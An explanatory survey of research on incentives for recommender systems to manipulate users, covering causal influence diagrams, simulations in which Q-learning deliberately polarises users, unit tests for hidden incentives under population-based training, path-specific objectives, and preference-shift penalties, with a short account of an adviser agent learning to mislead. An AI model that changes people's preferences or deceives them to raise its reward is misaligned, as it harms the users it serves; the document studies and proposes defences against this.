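A causal influence diagram is a graph of decisions, outcomes and rewards that shows through which variables a decision can affect reward. It usually has squares for decisions, circles for other variables and diamonds for rewards. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first directly affects the second, and an arrow into a decision shows what the system knows when it decides. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use a recommender as one of their examples. Its diagram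 contains two routes from the choice of posts to the number of clicks:

posts → clicks

posts → user's later opinions → clicks

The recommender can get clicks by showing people what already interests them or by changing their opinions. The designers in the example want it to do only the first.

Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* to make this distinction exact. Let U be the reward and X a variable such as the user's opinion. Write U(X_d) for the reward the system would get if it acted as usual but X took the value it would have had under some other decision d. There is an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every best policy,

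E[U(X_d)] ≠ E[U]

given what the system knows when it decides. Suppose the best policy shows political posts, which stir up the user's opinions. (The figures are invented.) A stirred-up user clicks on a political post 30% of the time. The same user, with the opinions they would have had after apolitical posts, would click on it 20% of the time. The post is the same in both cases, so the 10-point difference comes entirely through the user's opinions, and the incentive exists.

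A designer can tell whether such an incentive is possible without these numbers. Everitt and colleagues prove that, in a diagram with a single decision, an incentive on X is possible only if a chain of arrows runs from the decision through X to a reward. They also prove that whenever such a chain exists, some numbers would produce the incentive, though the real ones might not. Single-decision diagrams can still cover reinforcement learning, because the choice of a whole policy can count as one decision.

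The diagram is therefore useful for ruling out incentives, but it can't show how strong they are or which of two is stronger. It looks the same whether a change in opinion raises the click rate by 10 percentage points or by a thousandth of a point. Its conclusions also depend on the designer having drawn the right arrows. *Path-specific objectives*, one proposed remedy, are meant to train a system as if the unwanted path did not exist.

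The definition also leaves out side effects. A recommender whose only goal is to choose at random may still change users, but the changes don't help it reach that goal, so there is no instrumental control incentive. Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition, under which an objective creates an incentive for influence if every policy that is best for it leaves users different from how they would have been had the system done nothing. The random recommender can meet this definition. So can a system that shows clickbait to get clicks today, even though losing users' trust later does nothing to raise today's score. A designer who finds no path in the diagram has therefore ruled out a system that gains from changing users, but not one that changes them as a side effect.

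### Learnable and exploited tampering

Kasirzadeh and Evans apply these diagrams to recommenders that use reinforcement learning. They begin with two students, Alice and Bob, who have both clicked on the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, while Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records of the two are identical, but Alice is more likely to click on an article about national politics. For this reason, the graph of theirs described earlier includes each user's hidden interests. Followed through to the reward, it contains this path:

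recommendation → user's hidden interests → later behaviour → later reward

They call influence along this path *user tampering* and define two stages of it. Tampering is *learnable* if the system can affect the user's hidden interests and doing so would raise its expected reward. An algorithm *exploits* tampering if, in at least one state, its trained policy recommends something different from what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on users' later interests.

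The distinction matters in practice because a system can have an incentive to change users without ever acting on it. But the definition of exploitation covers more than manipulation. A recommender that avoids clickbait because it has learned that clickbait destroys trust behaves differently from one trained in a world where trust never changes, so it also meets the definition of exploiting tampering. The definition identifies policies that respond to their own effects on users, whether this helps or harms those users.

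This method is also hard to apply outside a simulator, because a platform has no users whose tastes are immune to recommendations, so engineers can't train the comparison policy on real people. Even in a simulator, two training runs may differ by chance, so researchers would need repeated runs in each world to attribute a difference to users' changing interests.

### A simulated news feed that polarises its users

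Kasirzadeh and Evans then used a small simulation to test whether a standard algorithm would exploit tampering. A recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each time choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns 1 point for each click. The table shows each user's initial chance of clicking on an item from each source.

| User | Left-wing | Centrist | Right-wing |
|---|---|---|---|
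| Strong left | 40% | 10% | 10% |
| Moderate left | 30% | 25% | 10% |
| Centrist | 20% | 40% | 20% |
| Moderate right | 10% | 25% | 30% |
| Strong right | 10% | 10% | 40% |

The recommender doesn't have these figures, only counts of how many items it has shown from each source and how many the user has clicked. The simulation also includes a polarisation effect. Each time a left-wing user gets a right-wing item, their chance of clicking on left-wing items is multiplied by a random factor that averages more than 1, with that chance capped at 75%. The same applies in reverse to right-wing users, and centrists don't change.

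The researchers used Q-learning, which learns a Q-value, an estimate of long-run reward, for each action in each state. They chose the basic form because it provably converges towards the best policy. The deep-learning versions common in research on recommenders might have settled on a harmless policy even if a harmful one brought more reward. The discount factor was 0.999, so the thirtieth recommendation counted for about 97% as much as the first.

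Over 10,000 test runs with each user, the policy treated left-wing users in three overlapping phases. For roughly the first quarter of the run, it mostly showed left-wing and centrist items and learned which way the user leaned. In the second quarter it mainly showed right-wing items, which the user seldom clicked. In the second half it returned to left-wing items, which the user now clicked more often. It treated right-wing users the same way, with left and right swapped. It showed the centrist user mainly centrist items, as one would expect if it had learned that centrists don't change. Retraining produced much the same policy each time, and the pattern also appeared with four kinds of user that were not used in training.

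Kasirzadeh and Evans infer exploitation from this pattern, without training a comparison policy on users whose tastes stay fixed. The inference is convincing because, once the system has identified a user as left-wing, a long run of right-wing items makes little sense unless it increases later reward.

They also compared the policy with two simpler recommenders. One chose sources at random throughout. The other, somewhat like a bandit, chose at random for the first third of the run and then always used the source with the best record so far. This second recommender earned about as much reward as the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this worrying, because training still kept converging on a policy that deliberately polarises people. But the second recommender also polarises people by accident and benefits from the result, since its ten random recommendations show a left-wing user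 about three right-wing items. A recommender that never showed opposing items after identifying the user would have given a better idea of how much the deliberate polarisation added to the reward.

The result depends on the assumed size of the polarisation effect. Suppose the system already knows that a user is on the strong left, and each right-wing item multiplies their chance of clicking on left-wing items by an invented factor of 1.1. Thirty left-wing items in a row would get 12 clicks on average. Seven right-wing items followed by 23 left-wing ones would get about 18, because the chance of a click on a left-wing item would have risen to the 75% limit. If the factor were below about 1.026, a single right-wing item would lose more clicks than it gained. With 1,000 recommendations instead of 30, a factor of 1.001 would be enough for a net gain, so a longer horizon makes much weaker effects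 worth exploiting.

The simulation builds in three of the four premises: recommendations change users, more polarised users click more, and the reward counts only clicks. It tests the fourth, that the system can learn to take advantage of this, and shows clearly that it can in a small problem with three sources and an effect that appears at once and never fades. Kasirzadeh and Evans based the effect on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but they acknowledge that their version is greatly simplified. The simulated users also never get bored or leave. Real people might close the app after seven items they dislike, and the strategy would then lose the system far more clicks.

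Carroll and colleagues (2022) found a similar tendency using a different model of how tastes change, taken from earlier work in economics. Reinforcement learning drove the simulated users' preferences towards a single point, while users who saw random items kept more varied tastes and drifted in the opposite direction. A myopic recommender also pushed preferences towards that point, though less strongly.

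## Testing whether a short-horizon system really ignores the future

Setting the discount factor (γ) to 0 is meant to stop training from favouring a recommendation because of its later effects on the user, but it may not always do so. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested a few very small environments and found that some training procedures with a γ of 0 still produced systems that gave up reward now for more reward later. Even when training does ignore later effects, a recommender can still change its users by accident, as one did in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues.

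### Shifts in the data and incentives to cause them

This paper introduced the term *auto-induced distributional shift* for changes that a learning system causes in its own inputs. If a model is trained to predict car crashes on summer data and then used on snowy roads, its data shift for reasons unrelated to the model. A system that warns drivers of collisions does shift its own data, by preventing crashes, but that shift is welcome. Such a shift is harmful only when it improves the system's score in a way its designers didn't want.

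A recommender can cause two forms of distribution shift. *Covariate shift* changes P(x), the mix of users the system serves. *Concept shift* changes P(y | x), what a given user wants or clicks. Either can raise the system's score without improving its recommendations. Suppose a recommender predicts clicks correctly 80% of the time for 500 users and 40% of the time for 500 others, for an average of 60%. If 250 users in the second group give up and leave, the average rises to 67%, even though the predictions have not improved.

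Krueger and colleagues call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve the system's measured performance. It is *revealed* to a learner if, with enough capacity and training, the learner would pick up that behaviour more often than by chance, and *hidden* otherwise. The learner *pursues* the incentive if it actually behaves that way. In the example, an incentive to drive away unpredictable users is present whatever the training method, but myopic training may hide it. Even if the incentive is revealed, the system may never pursue it, perhaps because it is too hard to tell which recommendations make people leave.

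Real systems are difficult to test. If a recommender leaves its users unchanged, the incentive to change them may be hidden from the model, or the model may be too weak or too briefly trained to act on it. Krueger and colleagues therefore built environments so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive revealed to it. They call these environments unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on single pieces of code.

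### A prediction test

In the supervised-learning test, a system predicts two numbers, y₁ and y₂, at every step, with no input to go on. The number y₂ always comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The number y₁ also has a mean of 0, but its variance depends on a hidden state s:

- when s = 1, y₁ has variance σ²;
- when s = 0, y₁ is always exactly 0.

The next state is 0 if the system's prediction for y₂ is above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. The score is the squared error, so the best prediction for the current step is 0 for both numbers.

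Predicting slightly more than 0.5 for y₂ adds 0.25 to the expected squared error now and removes σ² from the error at the next step. If σ² is 1, a system that always does this has an average total error of 1.25 per step, against 2 for a system that always predicts 0. It makes a slightly wrong prediction now so that the next step is easier to predict. A system that ignores the future should never do this, because the average of y₂ is 0 in either state.

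### A dilemma played against one's own past

The reinforcement-learning test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a standard puzzle in game theory in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate. Here a single agent plays against its own previous move. Its reward depends on what it did last time and what it does now:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
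| Defected last time | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 1/2 | 0 |

In both rows, cooperating lowers the current reward by 1/2, but it puts the agent in the bottom row instead of the top row for the next step, where rewards are higher by 1. Cooperating therefore gives a higher discounted return if γ is above 0.5, and an agent with a γ of 0 should always defect. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −1/2.

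An agent fails this test if it cooperates, because cooperating corresponds to a recommender accepting fewer clicks today so that the user will be more responsive tomorrow. The agent has no record of its previous move, and its policy is a single number, the probability that it defects. Krueger and colleagues trained it with REINFORCE, the algorithm used in YouTube's candidate generator, but with the discount factor γ set to 0.

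### Which training procedures failed

Learners given ordinary training passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added *population-based training*, a common way to tune a learning system automatically by training many learners side by side. After a set number of steps, called the interval, it replaces the worst-performing 20% with copies of the best-performing 20%, then makes small random changes to settings such as the learning rate. They call the ordinary training the inner loop and the copying the outer loop.

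With large populations, this procedure often failed both tests, even though the inner loop and the rewards were unchanged. The dilemma test used populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners. Failures were more common in larger populations because they are more likely to include a few learners that cooperate a lot by chance. Failures were also more common with short intervals, which give the outer loop more chances to copy those learners.

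One explanation is that the outer loop compares results over a longer period than the inner loop. Starting from a cooperative move, ten steps of cooperating bring a total reward of 0, while ten steps of defecting bring −4 (one reward of 1/2, then nine of −1/2). Any procedure that compares ten-step totals will therefore favour the cooperator. To test this explanation, Krueger and colleagues replaced the copying with an outer loop that adjusted the agents to raise their summed reward over the whole interval. As the explanation predicts, the agents then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step.

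Population-based training failed the test even with an interval of one step, although it always compared learners by their reward on the last step alone. The likely cause is a correlation between a learner's past and present moves. A learner that defects now has probably been defecting for a while, so it usually earns −1/2, while one that cooperates now has probably cooperated before and usually earns 0. Because the reward reflects the learner's own earlier choices, a single step is enough to make the cooperator look better.

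Krueger and colleagues illustrate this with five learners that all cooperate until one begins to defect. The defector earns 1/2 while the others earn 0, so copying turns another learner into a defector. At the next step, the original defector earns −1/2. Krueger and colleagues say the cycle then repeats, but under the rules they give, defection dies out. Two steps after the first defection, both defectors earn −1/2 while the three cooperators still earn 0, so copying turns both defectors back into cooperators over the next few steps.

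### A myopic learner that cooperates without an outer loop

The same correlation can mislead a single learner. Krueger and colleagues trained agents by Q-learning with a γ of 0, so each agent tracked only the average reward that followed each move. It chose the move with the higher average 90% of the time and moved at random otherwise.

If the agent were equally likely to have cooperated or defected on its previous move, defecting would earn 0 on average and cooperating −1/2, so the agent would defect. But an agent that usually repeats its previous move mostly receives two of the four rewards in the table: −1/2 for defecting after defecting and 0 for cooperating after cooperating. While it cooperates, its occasional random defections earn 1/2 and raise the average for defecting. Eventually it switches to defecting, earns −1/2 several times in a row, and returns to cooperating. In three of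 the first five runs, the agent kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, with both averages close to −0.07.

This result is more fragile than it sounds. In a larger set of 30 runs that included those five, 10 agents mostly cooperated. The researchers also had to start each agent with one artificial memory of a bad result from defecting, and with its previous move set to cooperate. Without this setup, every agent learned to defect. Once established, though, cooperation lasted, even in runs of 50,000 steps.

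The mistake depends on what the agent can observe. Defecting is better by 1/2 in both rows of the table, so an agent that recorded its last move and kept separate averages for the two rows would soon learn to defect. A recommender is in a similar position to the misled agent when its earlier choices have changed users in ways its records don't show.

### A simulated news recommender

Krueger and colleagues also built a toy news service to find out whether the procedures that fail the unit tests would affect users in a setting more like a real platform. It has ten types of user and ten types of article. At each step:

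1. The simulation draws a user, with more loyal types more likely to appear.
2. The recommender, a small neural network, puts one type of article at the top of the page.
3. The user clicks an article according to their interests, and the recommender learns from the click.
4. That user type's loyalty changes in proportion to its interest in the top article.
5. Its interest in the topic of the top article always rises a little, and its other interests shrink to compensate.

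The rule for loyalty produces covariate shift, and the rule for interests produces concept shift. Loyalty changes the user base quickly because its effect on a type's share of visits is exponential. Suppose all ten types start with equal loyalty, and one visits 100 times, each time getting an article that interests it as much as the model allows. Its loyalty rises by 3. If the other types' loyalty hasn't changed, it is now about 20 times as likely to appear as each of them and accounts for 69% of visits. In the researchers' runs, a single type usually came to dominate after a few hundred steps.

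The simulation's rules make users drift under any training method, so the experiment tests whether an outer loop, population-based training, adds to the drift. The researchers ran 20 trials with the outer loop and 20 without, using matched random numbers. Each trial had 20 recommenders. The outer loop copied the most accurate ones every ten steps but didn't tune any settings. With copying, recommenders became accurate sooner, the user base and users' interests changed faster, and interests changed more overall.

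More accurate recommenders would cause more drift anyway, because they keep showing people topics they already like. Krueger and colleagues therefore also compared recommenders at the same accuracy. Those from population-based training had caused more of both kinds of shift above 60% accuracy, but less at low accuracy. The researchers conclude that only fairly strong learners can use the incentive that the outer loop reveals. The comparison does not completely separate cause from effect, because accuracy in this simulation is partly a result of drift, as users with narrower interests are easier to predict.

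The pattern also depends on the simulation's settings. It held as long as the user types started out about equally common and loyalty changed faster than interests. No part of the simulation was fitted to data from a real platform, so its speeds and sizes are weak evidence of how fast real audiences change.

### Moving learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed *context swapping* as a remedy. Each of N learners normally trains in its own copy of the environment, but with context swapping, all of them move to the next copy after every step. A learner that cooperates in the dilemma test still loses 1/2 in reward, but the benefit of 1 goes to whichever learner arrives next. The outer loop then tends to copy the learner that received the benefit instead of the one that cooperated.

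This worked well in the unit tests. Cooperation fell to nearly the level of ordinary training, and no Q-learning agent kept cooperating most of the time. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an interval of one step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

In the news simulation, context swapping had no clear effect on the drift when used with population-based training, and mainly made learning harder when used without it. Krueger and colleagues believe the method doesn't suit this environment. The 20 copies start with the same users but grow apart, so a recommender that has learned about one audience has to serve a different one at the next step.

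Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, repeated the news experiment with 100 sets of random numbers and 2,000 steps. Context swapping slowed learning, so it slowed the drift in users' preferences at first, but it later made the drift larger than it would have been without swapping. Training on many different audiences acted as regularisation by keeping each model from fitting one audience too closely. The models became more accurate and showed users their favourite topics more consistently, which changed users' preferences more.

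Farquhar and colleagues also point out that context swapping only weakens the incentive, because each learner returns to the same copy. With 20 copies, that happens 100 times in 2,000 steps. Returning brings no benefit in the dilemma test, where a move affects only the next step, but in the news simulation changes in users' interests persist, so a recommender that comes back can still benefit from what it did earlier.

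In the repeated experiment, even a recommender that chose articles at random caused some drift. The path-specific objectives that Farquhar and colleagues tested reduced the drift but did not remove it.

### Selection around a real recommender

Staff at a platform do something like population-based training when they compare versions of a recommender and keep the best. Even if every version has a γ of 0, staff who tune settings, choose models or approve launches by watch time over two months will favor versions that increase watch time over that period, including by changing what people want. In an A/B test, each version's result includes the effect of such changes because the same users stay with it throughout, just as learners stay in their own copies of the environment when there is no context swapping.

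This is an inference from toy experiments. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) makes the same inference, but claims only that repeated training and tuning "might exert optimization pressure" towards long-term manipulation that raises profits. Platform staff also usually have less control than the outer loop in these experiments. Population-based training copies a learner's parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned) many times during a run, while staff mostly choose between settings and designs, and do so much less often. The staff's choices are more like population-based training if each new version continues training from the last winner's parameters.

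The clearest evidence that platforms run such an outer loop comes from YouTube. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes YouTube's ranking as two nested problems. In the inner problem, a model trains on a reward based on what users do within a session. In the outer problem, agents built on Google's Gemini language models rewrite the model's design, its training algorithm or the reward. The agents test the most promising versions on live traffic and judge them by company metrics that take days or weeks to respond. Human engineers supply the initial idea and review the results at the end.

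In one of these projects, the agents had no offline score to guide them, so selection depended entirely on live results. In two weeks they tuned four settings of the reward and raised YouTube's overall main metric by 0.05%. Engineers had tried for several months without finding settings that improved both that metric and the one for the page in question. Selecting on slow metrics can therefore change what a deployed recommender is rewarded for in training.

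YouTube's inner model already uses reinforcement learning to estimate long-term value, so the results don't show that selection can make a myopic recommender act as if it had a longer horizon. Wang and colleagues also don't name the company metrics or report whether users' tastes changed.

Automation strengthens the outer loop. Wang and colleagues report that the agents run about 100 experiments a week, compared with one to ten for people working by hand. In the unit tests, larger populations made failure more likely, so a platform that tries more versions has more chances to find one that benefits from changing its users.

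It also has more chances to pick a version that did well only by luck. YouTube's gains have margins of error of about ±0.03 percentage points. At that precision, the luckiest of 100 useless changes would, on average, appear to raise the metric by about 0.04%, nearly as much as the changes YouTube launched. *AutoLR* (2026) describes a similar system for automating research on recommenders that had this problem. The system sometimes promoted a version because of noise and then used it as the baseline for later comparisons, which produced apparent progress that nobody could reproduce. Selection this noisy does little to consistently favour any kind of version, including versions that influence users.

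The metrics can also mislead more systematically when the versions keep different users. *Retention Induced Biases in a Recommendation System with Heterogeneous Users* (2024) models an A/B test on users who vary in how readily they leave. In this model, the version with better recommendations also has more users in the long run. During the test, however, the version with the higher average recommendation quality can be the one that loses users faster. Staff who choose a version by only one of these metrics may therefore promote the worse algorithm.

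Many outer loops are also too short to reward slow changes in taste. *CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta that adjusts a live video recommender every three days. The agent uses the measured effects of its earlier changes and a memory of the last three cycles to decide how many candidate videos each source may contribute, with the aim of raising engagement within a fixed computing budget. Its decisions improved over successive cycles. If a change in users takes a month to reach half its final size, only about 7% of it will have appeared after three days. The agent also leaves the ranking model's parameters alone, which limits the kinds of influence it could come across.

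γ is therefore only one of the numbers to check when choosing a horizon. If staff choose between versions of a recommender by 60-day retention, there is some pressure toward higher 60-day retention even when every version has a γ of 0. The strength of this pressure depends on how many versions staff compare, how precisely they measure each one, and how much the versions differ in their lasting effects on users. Like a longer horizon, it discourages clickbait that drives people away.

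Krueger and colleagues suggest using their unit tests to compare training methods. The tests take little compute, but they evaluate a training procedure rather than a finished model, so engineers would have to include the tuning and selection steps. Passing would show only that the procedure ignores the future in a very simple environment.

A platform could also imitate context swapping by redrawing its test groups every day, as Google did with one group in its study of ads. Each version's results would then include little of its lasting effect on users. But staff would also lose the evidence that long tests are meant to provide, such as signs that a version slowly wears people out.

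## Limiting a recommender's influence on its users

A short horizon prevents some kinds of influence on users, but it also leaves out delayed harms. Two methods keep the long horizon and change the reward instead. The first, *path-specific objectives*, excludes any reward that an action earns by changing the user's preferences. The second forecasts how a policy would change those preferences and penalizes the change. Researchers have tested both in simulations, and each needs information that would be hard for a real platform to get.

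### Leaving preferences out of the score

Few designers could specify in a reward which preferences users should have. Farquhar and colleagues therefore try to remove the system's incentive to change users' preferences. They call part of a system's surroundings *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example. Designers may have no defensible way to rank them, or may think it wrong to build a ranking into software.

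Removing the incentive to influence something delicate protects it only if it is also *stable*, meaning that actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare this to a puzzle box that opens under pressure in the right places but stays shut when someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves and are influenced in many directions. One example of ordinary behaviour causing harm disproves stability, but nobody has a general way to prove it.

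The first test is a small puzzle in which an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A person stands on the short path, next to a river, and the person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | Reward 1, end | Reward 1, end |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10, end |
| Barge | Person falls in, reward 0 | Nothing happens |

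A standard agent barges the person into the river, takes the short path and earns 10. A penalty of 11 for barging would reduce that to −1 and solve the problem here, but designers can't write such a penalty for every way of changing someone's beliefs. An agent with a path-specific objective needs no penalty. In the simplest version, it scores each action as if the person will stay where they are. Barging then appears to achieve nothing, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1. The designers want this outcome despite the lower reward, because the reward leaves out something they care about.

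The agent still responds to changes it did not plan. Farquhar and colleagues also ran a version that acts at random 10% of the time. It sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident and then took the short path, which was now clear. It averaged 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty for barging. A recommender of this kind would likewise serve a user's new taste, even if its own earlier recommendations had accidentally created that taste.

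In general, let Z be the delicate state and U the total reward. Write Z(a) for the value Z takes after action a, and Z(d) for the value it would have taken after some default action d. Ordinary training chooses the action with the highest expected value of

U(a, Z(a))

while path-specific training uses

U(a, Z(d))

Action a still affects the reward in every way except through Z. The designer has to supply Z(d), the preferences that would have existed anyway, and Farquhar and colleagues give three ways to do it:

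- A *policy baseline* simulates how preferences would develop under a policy the designer trusts. This is the most principled choice, but it needs a good simulator.
- A *state baseline* applies a rule for how preferences usually develop, for example that a favourite topic becomes slightly more of a favourite at each step.
- A *fixed state* holds preferences at a recorded value, which is reasonable if they would have changed little.

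Whichever method the designer uses, the result must not depend on the action under evaluation, or the incentive returns.

### Choosing what to protect

The designer must also decide which user characteristics count as delicate. In the earlier invented example, an app chose between clickbait, good content and taste-shaping content. The table gives the average minutes per day that the system would credit to each when γ is 0.9.

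| Treated as delicate | Clickbait | Good content | Taste-shaping content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.8 | 6 | 7.2 |
| Tastes | 2.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Tastes and trust | 10 | 6 | 0 |

If the score leaves out changes in taste, taste-shaping content scores nothing, because a user with the original tastes wouldn't watch it. The system then chooses good content at any γ above 0.5, and the designer doesn't have to worry about setting the horizon too long. But if the score also leaves out changes in trust, it credits clickbait with 10 minutes every day, and the system chooses clickbait at every horizon. Leaving out both changes therefore removes the main benefit of looking ahead. In their simulated recommender, Farquhar and colleagues treat users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, because they consider it acceptable for a service to build loyalty by being good.

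### Frozen preference models

The simplest path-specific objective for a recommender is a frozen preference model, which Everitt and colleagues proposed in 2021. Designers train a separate model of what the user likes, then stop updating it. The recommender earns reward for the clicks this model predicts instead of the clicks that occur, so changing the user's opinions no longer raises its reward.

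A comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021), a critique of this proposal, gives a simple numerical example. A site suggests five posts in turn, and the user leaves at the first one that doesn't appeal. The user has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post. After reading one panda post, the user becomes a fan and clicks on every later one.

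| Five posts about | Expected clicks | Clicks a frozen model predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cats | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Pandas | 2.00 | 0.66 |

A recommender that maximises real clicks shows pandas, and one with a frozen model shows cats. The method works as intended, but it blocks welcome changes in users' tastes along with harmful ones, and few people would object to becoming fond of pandas.

The frozen model has to predict what the original user would click, before earlier posts had influenced them. Everitt and colleagues suggest training it to predict the clicks each post would get if the site offered it on its own. The commenter points out that the site could collect such data by showing each user only one post, but it would then have far less data, so recommendations might get much worse. Ordinary click logs are plentiful, but they mix users' original opinions with opinions the feed has influenced.

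Armstrong and Gorman raise a problem that more data of the same kind can't solve. In their example, a mobile game pairs a new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive mace. The player loses, comes to overrate the mace, and also learns how to use one by watching. Because these two changes always occur together, a model can predict the player's purchases equally well from either. Freezing the player's opinion of the mace removes the incentive to choose that opponent only if the model relies on that opinion. If the model relies on the player's skill instead, the game keeps choosing the opponent with the mace. The data can't show which model is right, because no player in it has learned to use the mace without also overrating it.

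A recommender could fail in the same way. Designers might hold a user's taste for angry clips fixed but include in the click model's inputs the accounts the user has followed since. The new follows would then be a proxy for the new taste.

### Less drift in a simulation

Farquhar and colleagues tested path-specific objectives in Krueger and colleagues' toy news service, where population-based training repeatedly copies the most successful recommenders. They changed only the score used to choose which recommenders to copy. The new score measured how well each recommender did with users whose interests had followed one of the three baselines, rather than with the interests users actually had by then. The policy baseline simulated users' interests under random recommendations, and the fixed-state baseline kept their interests as they were at the start.

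All three baselines reduced the drift in users' interests by about the same amount, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. The recommenders were about as accurate as before, and users' loyalty changed about as much as it had before, as the designers intended. Training took less than 15% longer.

Some drift remained, and even random recommendations caused some. Users' interests in this simulation are not stable in the sense described above, so a recommender changes them even when it has no incentive to. Something similar could happen on a real platform if the content that most interests a user also radicalises them. A recommender trained only to interest that user would then do harm as a side effect, and removing its incentive to change beliefs would not prevent it.

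Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't identify these path-specific effects beyond a single time step, a problem the simulation avoids. Suppose a clip leads someone to follow a channel. The channel gives them more to watch and slowly changes their taste, but only the first effect should count towards the clip's score. To score the clip, a designer needs to know how much this person would watch if they followed the channel but had the taste they would have had without it. No real user is in that position, and random assignment can't put one there. In a simulator, the designer can set the person's taste separately from whether they follow the channel. On a real platform, the designer would need further assumptions, a correct causal graph and a way to observe people's preferences.

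Path-specific objectives can also prevent a system from learning anything useful. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests them in two small games. In one, an adviser knows a number that another player must bet on. The adviser earns reward when the bet is right, but one time in ten it can earn more by misleading the other player. Removing the path from the advice to the bet prevented deception, but the adviser learned nothing, because influencing the bet was its only way to earn reward.

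Sahbane and colleagues had more success with *shielding*, which tests each candidate policy for deception and adopts it only if it passes. The adviser then learned to report the number honestly every time. But shielding needs a safe policy to start from, and their check covered every possible situation, which is feasible only in a very small game. Shielding also needs an exact definition of the forbidden behaviour. They had one for deception, but preventing unwanted changes in preference would require defining those changes, which path-specific objectives are meant to avoid.

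### Forecasting how preferences will move

The second method deals with side effects by measuring how users change, whatever the cause. Carroll and colleagues (2022) propose using a platform's ordinary logs to learn how preferences change, then simulating a new policy before any real user sees it.

They describe a user's preferences at step t by a list of numbers uₜ and an item by a similar list x. The user's engagement with the item is the product u·x, which is high when the two match. The platform never observes u, so the method assumes a *choice model*, a formula for how people choose from a slate of recommendations:

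P(user picks x) ∝ (x's share of the slate) × exp(β u·x)

β measures how consistently people follow their preferences. Suppose half the items on a slate match the user perfectly (u·x = 1) and the other half leave them indifferent (u·x = 0). The user is 2.7 times as likely to pick a matching item as an indifferent one when β is 1, and about 55 times as likely when β is 4.

The forecast then takes four steps:

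1. Train a neural network on past slates and choices. Its output is a probability distribution over the user's present preferences. The choice model converts this into a prediction of the user's next choice, and training makes the prediction more accurate.
2. Take a user's history and let the new policy pick the next slate.
3. Draw a simulated choice from the prediction, add the slate and the choice to the history, and repeat until the chosen horizon.
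4. Simulate many such futures and average the preferences at each step.

The network needs the slates as well as the choices because a feed can change while its users' tastes stay the same. Luo and colleagues believe this happened after the bedtime clips.

A forecast that starts today also misses any influence the platform has already had. Carroll and colleagues therefore train another network to estimate a user's initial preferences from their later choices. The designer can then simulate how those initial preferences would have changed under a different recommender.

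### Penalising the shift

To decide which changes to penalise, Carroll and colleagues name a few that they consider safe and measure how far a policy departs from them. Their distance is

D = Σ E[xₜ·uₜ − xₜ·uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ]

where xₜ is the item the user picks, uₜ their preferences at that moment, and uₜˢᵃᶠᵉ the preferences they would have had after a safe change. D is therefore the part of a user's engagement that depends on their preferences having moved away from the safe ones. In the paper's simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle. If a user's taste has turned by 30° and they pick items that match it exactly, the distance from their original taste is 1 − cos 30°, or 0.13 per step. If it has turned by 140°, the distance is 1.77.

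Carroll and colleagues use two safe baselines. One is the user's initial preferences, which they call very crude because people change anyway. The other is *natural preference shifts*, meaning how the user's preferences would have changed without the recommender's steering. Ideally, these would be the shifts of someone who could see and take in everything available. Since no such person exists, they use a user with a random feed instead.

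The penalised objective is total engagement, minus ν₁ times the distance from initial preferences, minus ν₂ times the distance from natural ones. Engagement under current preferences appears in all three terms, so the objective simplifies to

(1 − ν₁ − ν₂) × value under current preferences + ν₁ × value under initial preferences + ν₂ × value under natural preferences

Carroll and colleagues weight the three values equally, which corresponds to setting ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. The system then looks for items that would suit the user as they are now, as they were at the start, and as they would be had they been shown a random feed.

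The table gives the total value of the chosen items under each set of preferences, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs. The long-horizon systems had a γ of 0.99.

| System | Current preferences (engagement) | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
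| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the long-horizon system got the most engagement, but from items that had slightly negative value by the users' initial preferences. With the penalty, it had the highest sum of the four systems. It beat the penalised myopic system, so looking ahead helped once the objective accounted for preference shifts. The penalised myopic system favours slates that currently suit all three versions of the user, but it ignores their later effects.

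The penalised systems were also trained to raise this sum, so a high score is evidence that training worked, not that users are better off. The penalty also cut engagement by 30%, to below that of the unpenalised myopic system. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, but a platform probably wouldn't, since the live tests at YouTube and Kuaishou described earlier produced gains of less than 1%.

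The penalised long-horizon system chose items that scored 6.21 under users' initial preferences and 5.28 under their current ones. Its distance from the initial preferences is therefore −0.93, so the penalty became a bonus for matching users' initial preferences better than their current ones. A designer who wanted only to discourage harmful shifts could prevent this by never letting the penalty fall below zero.

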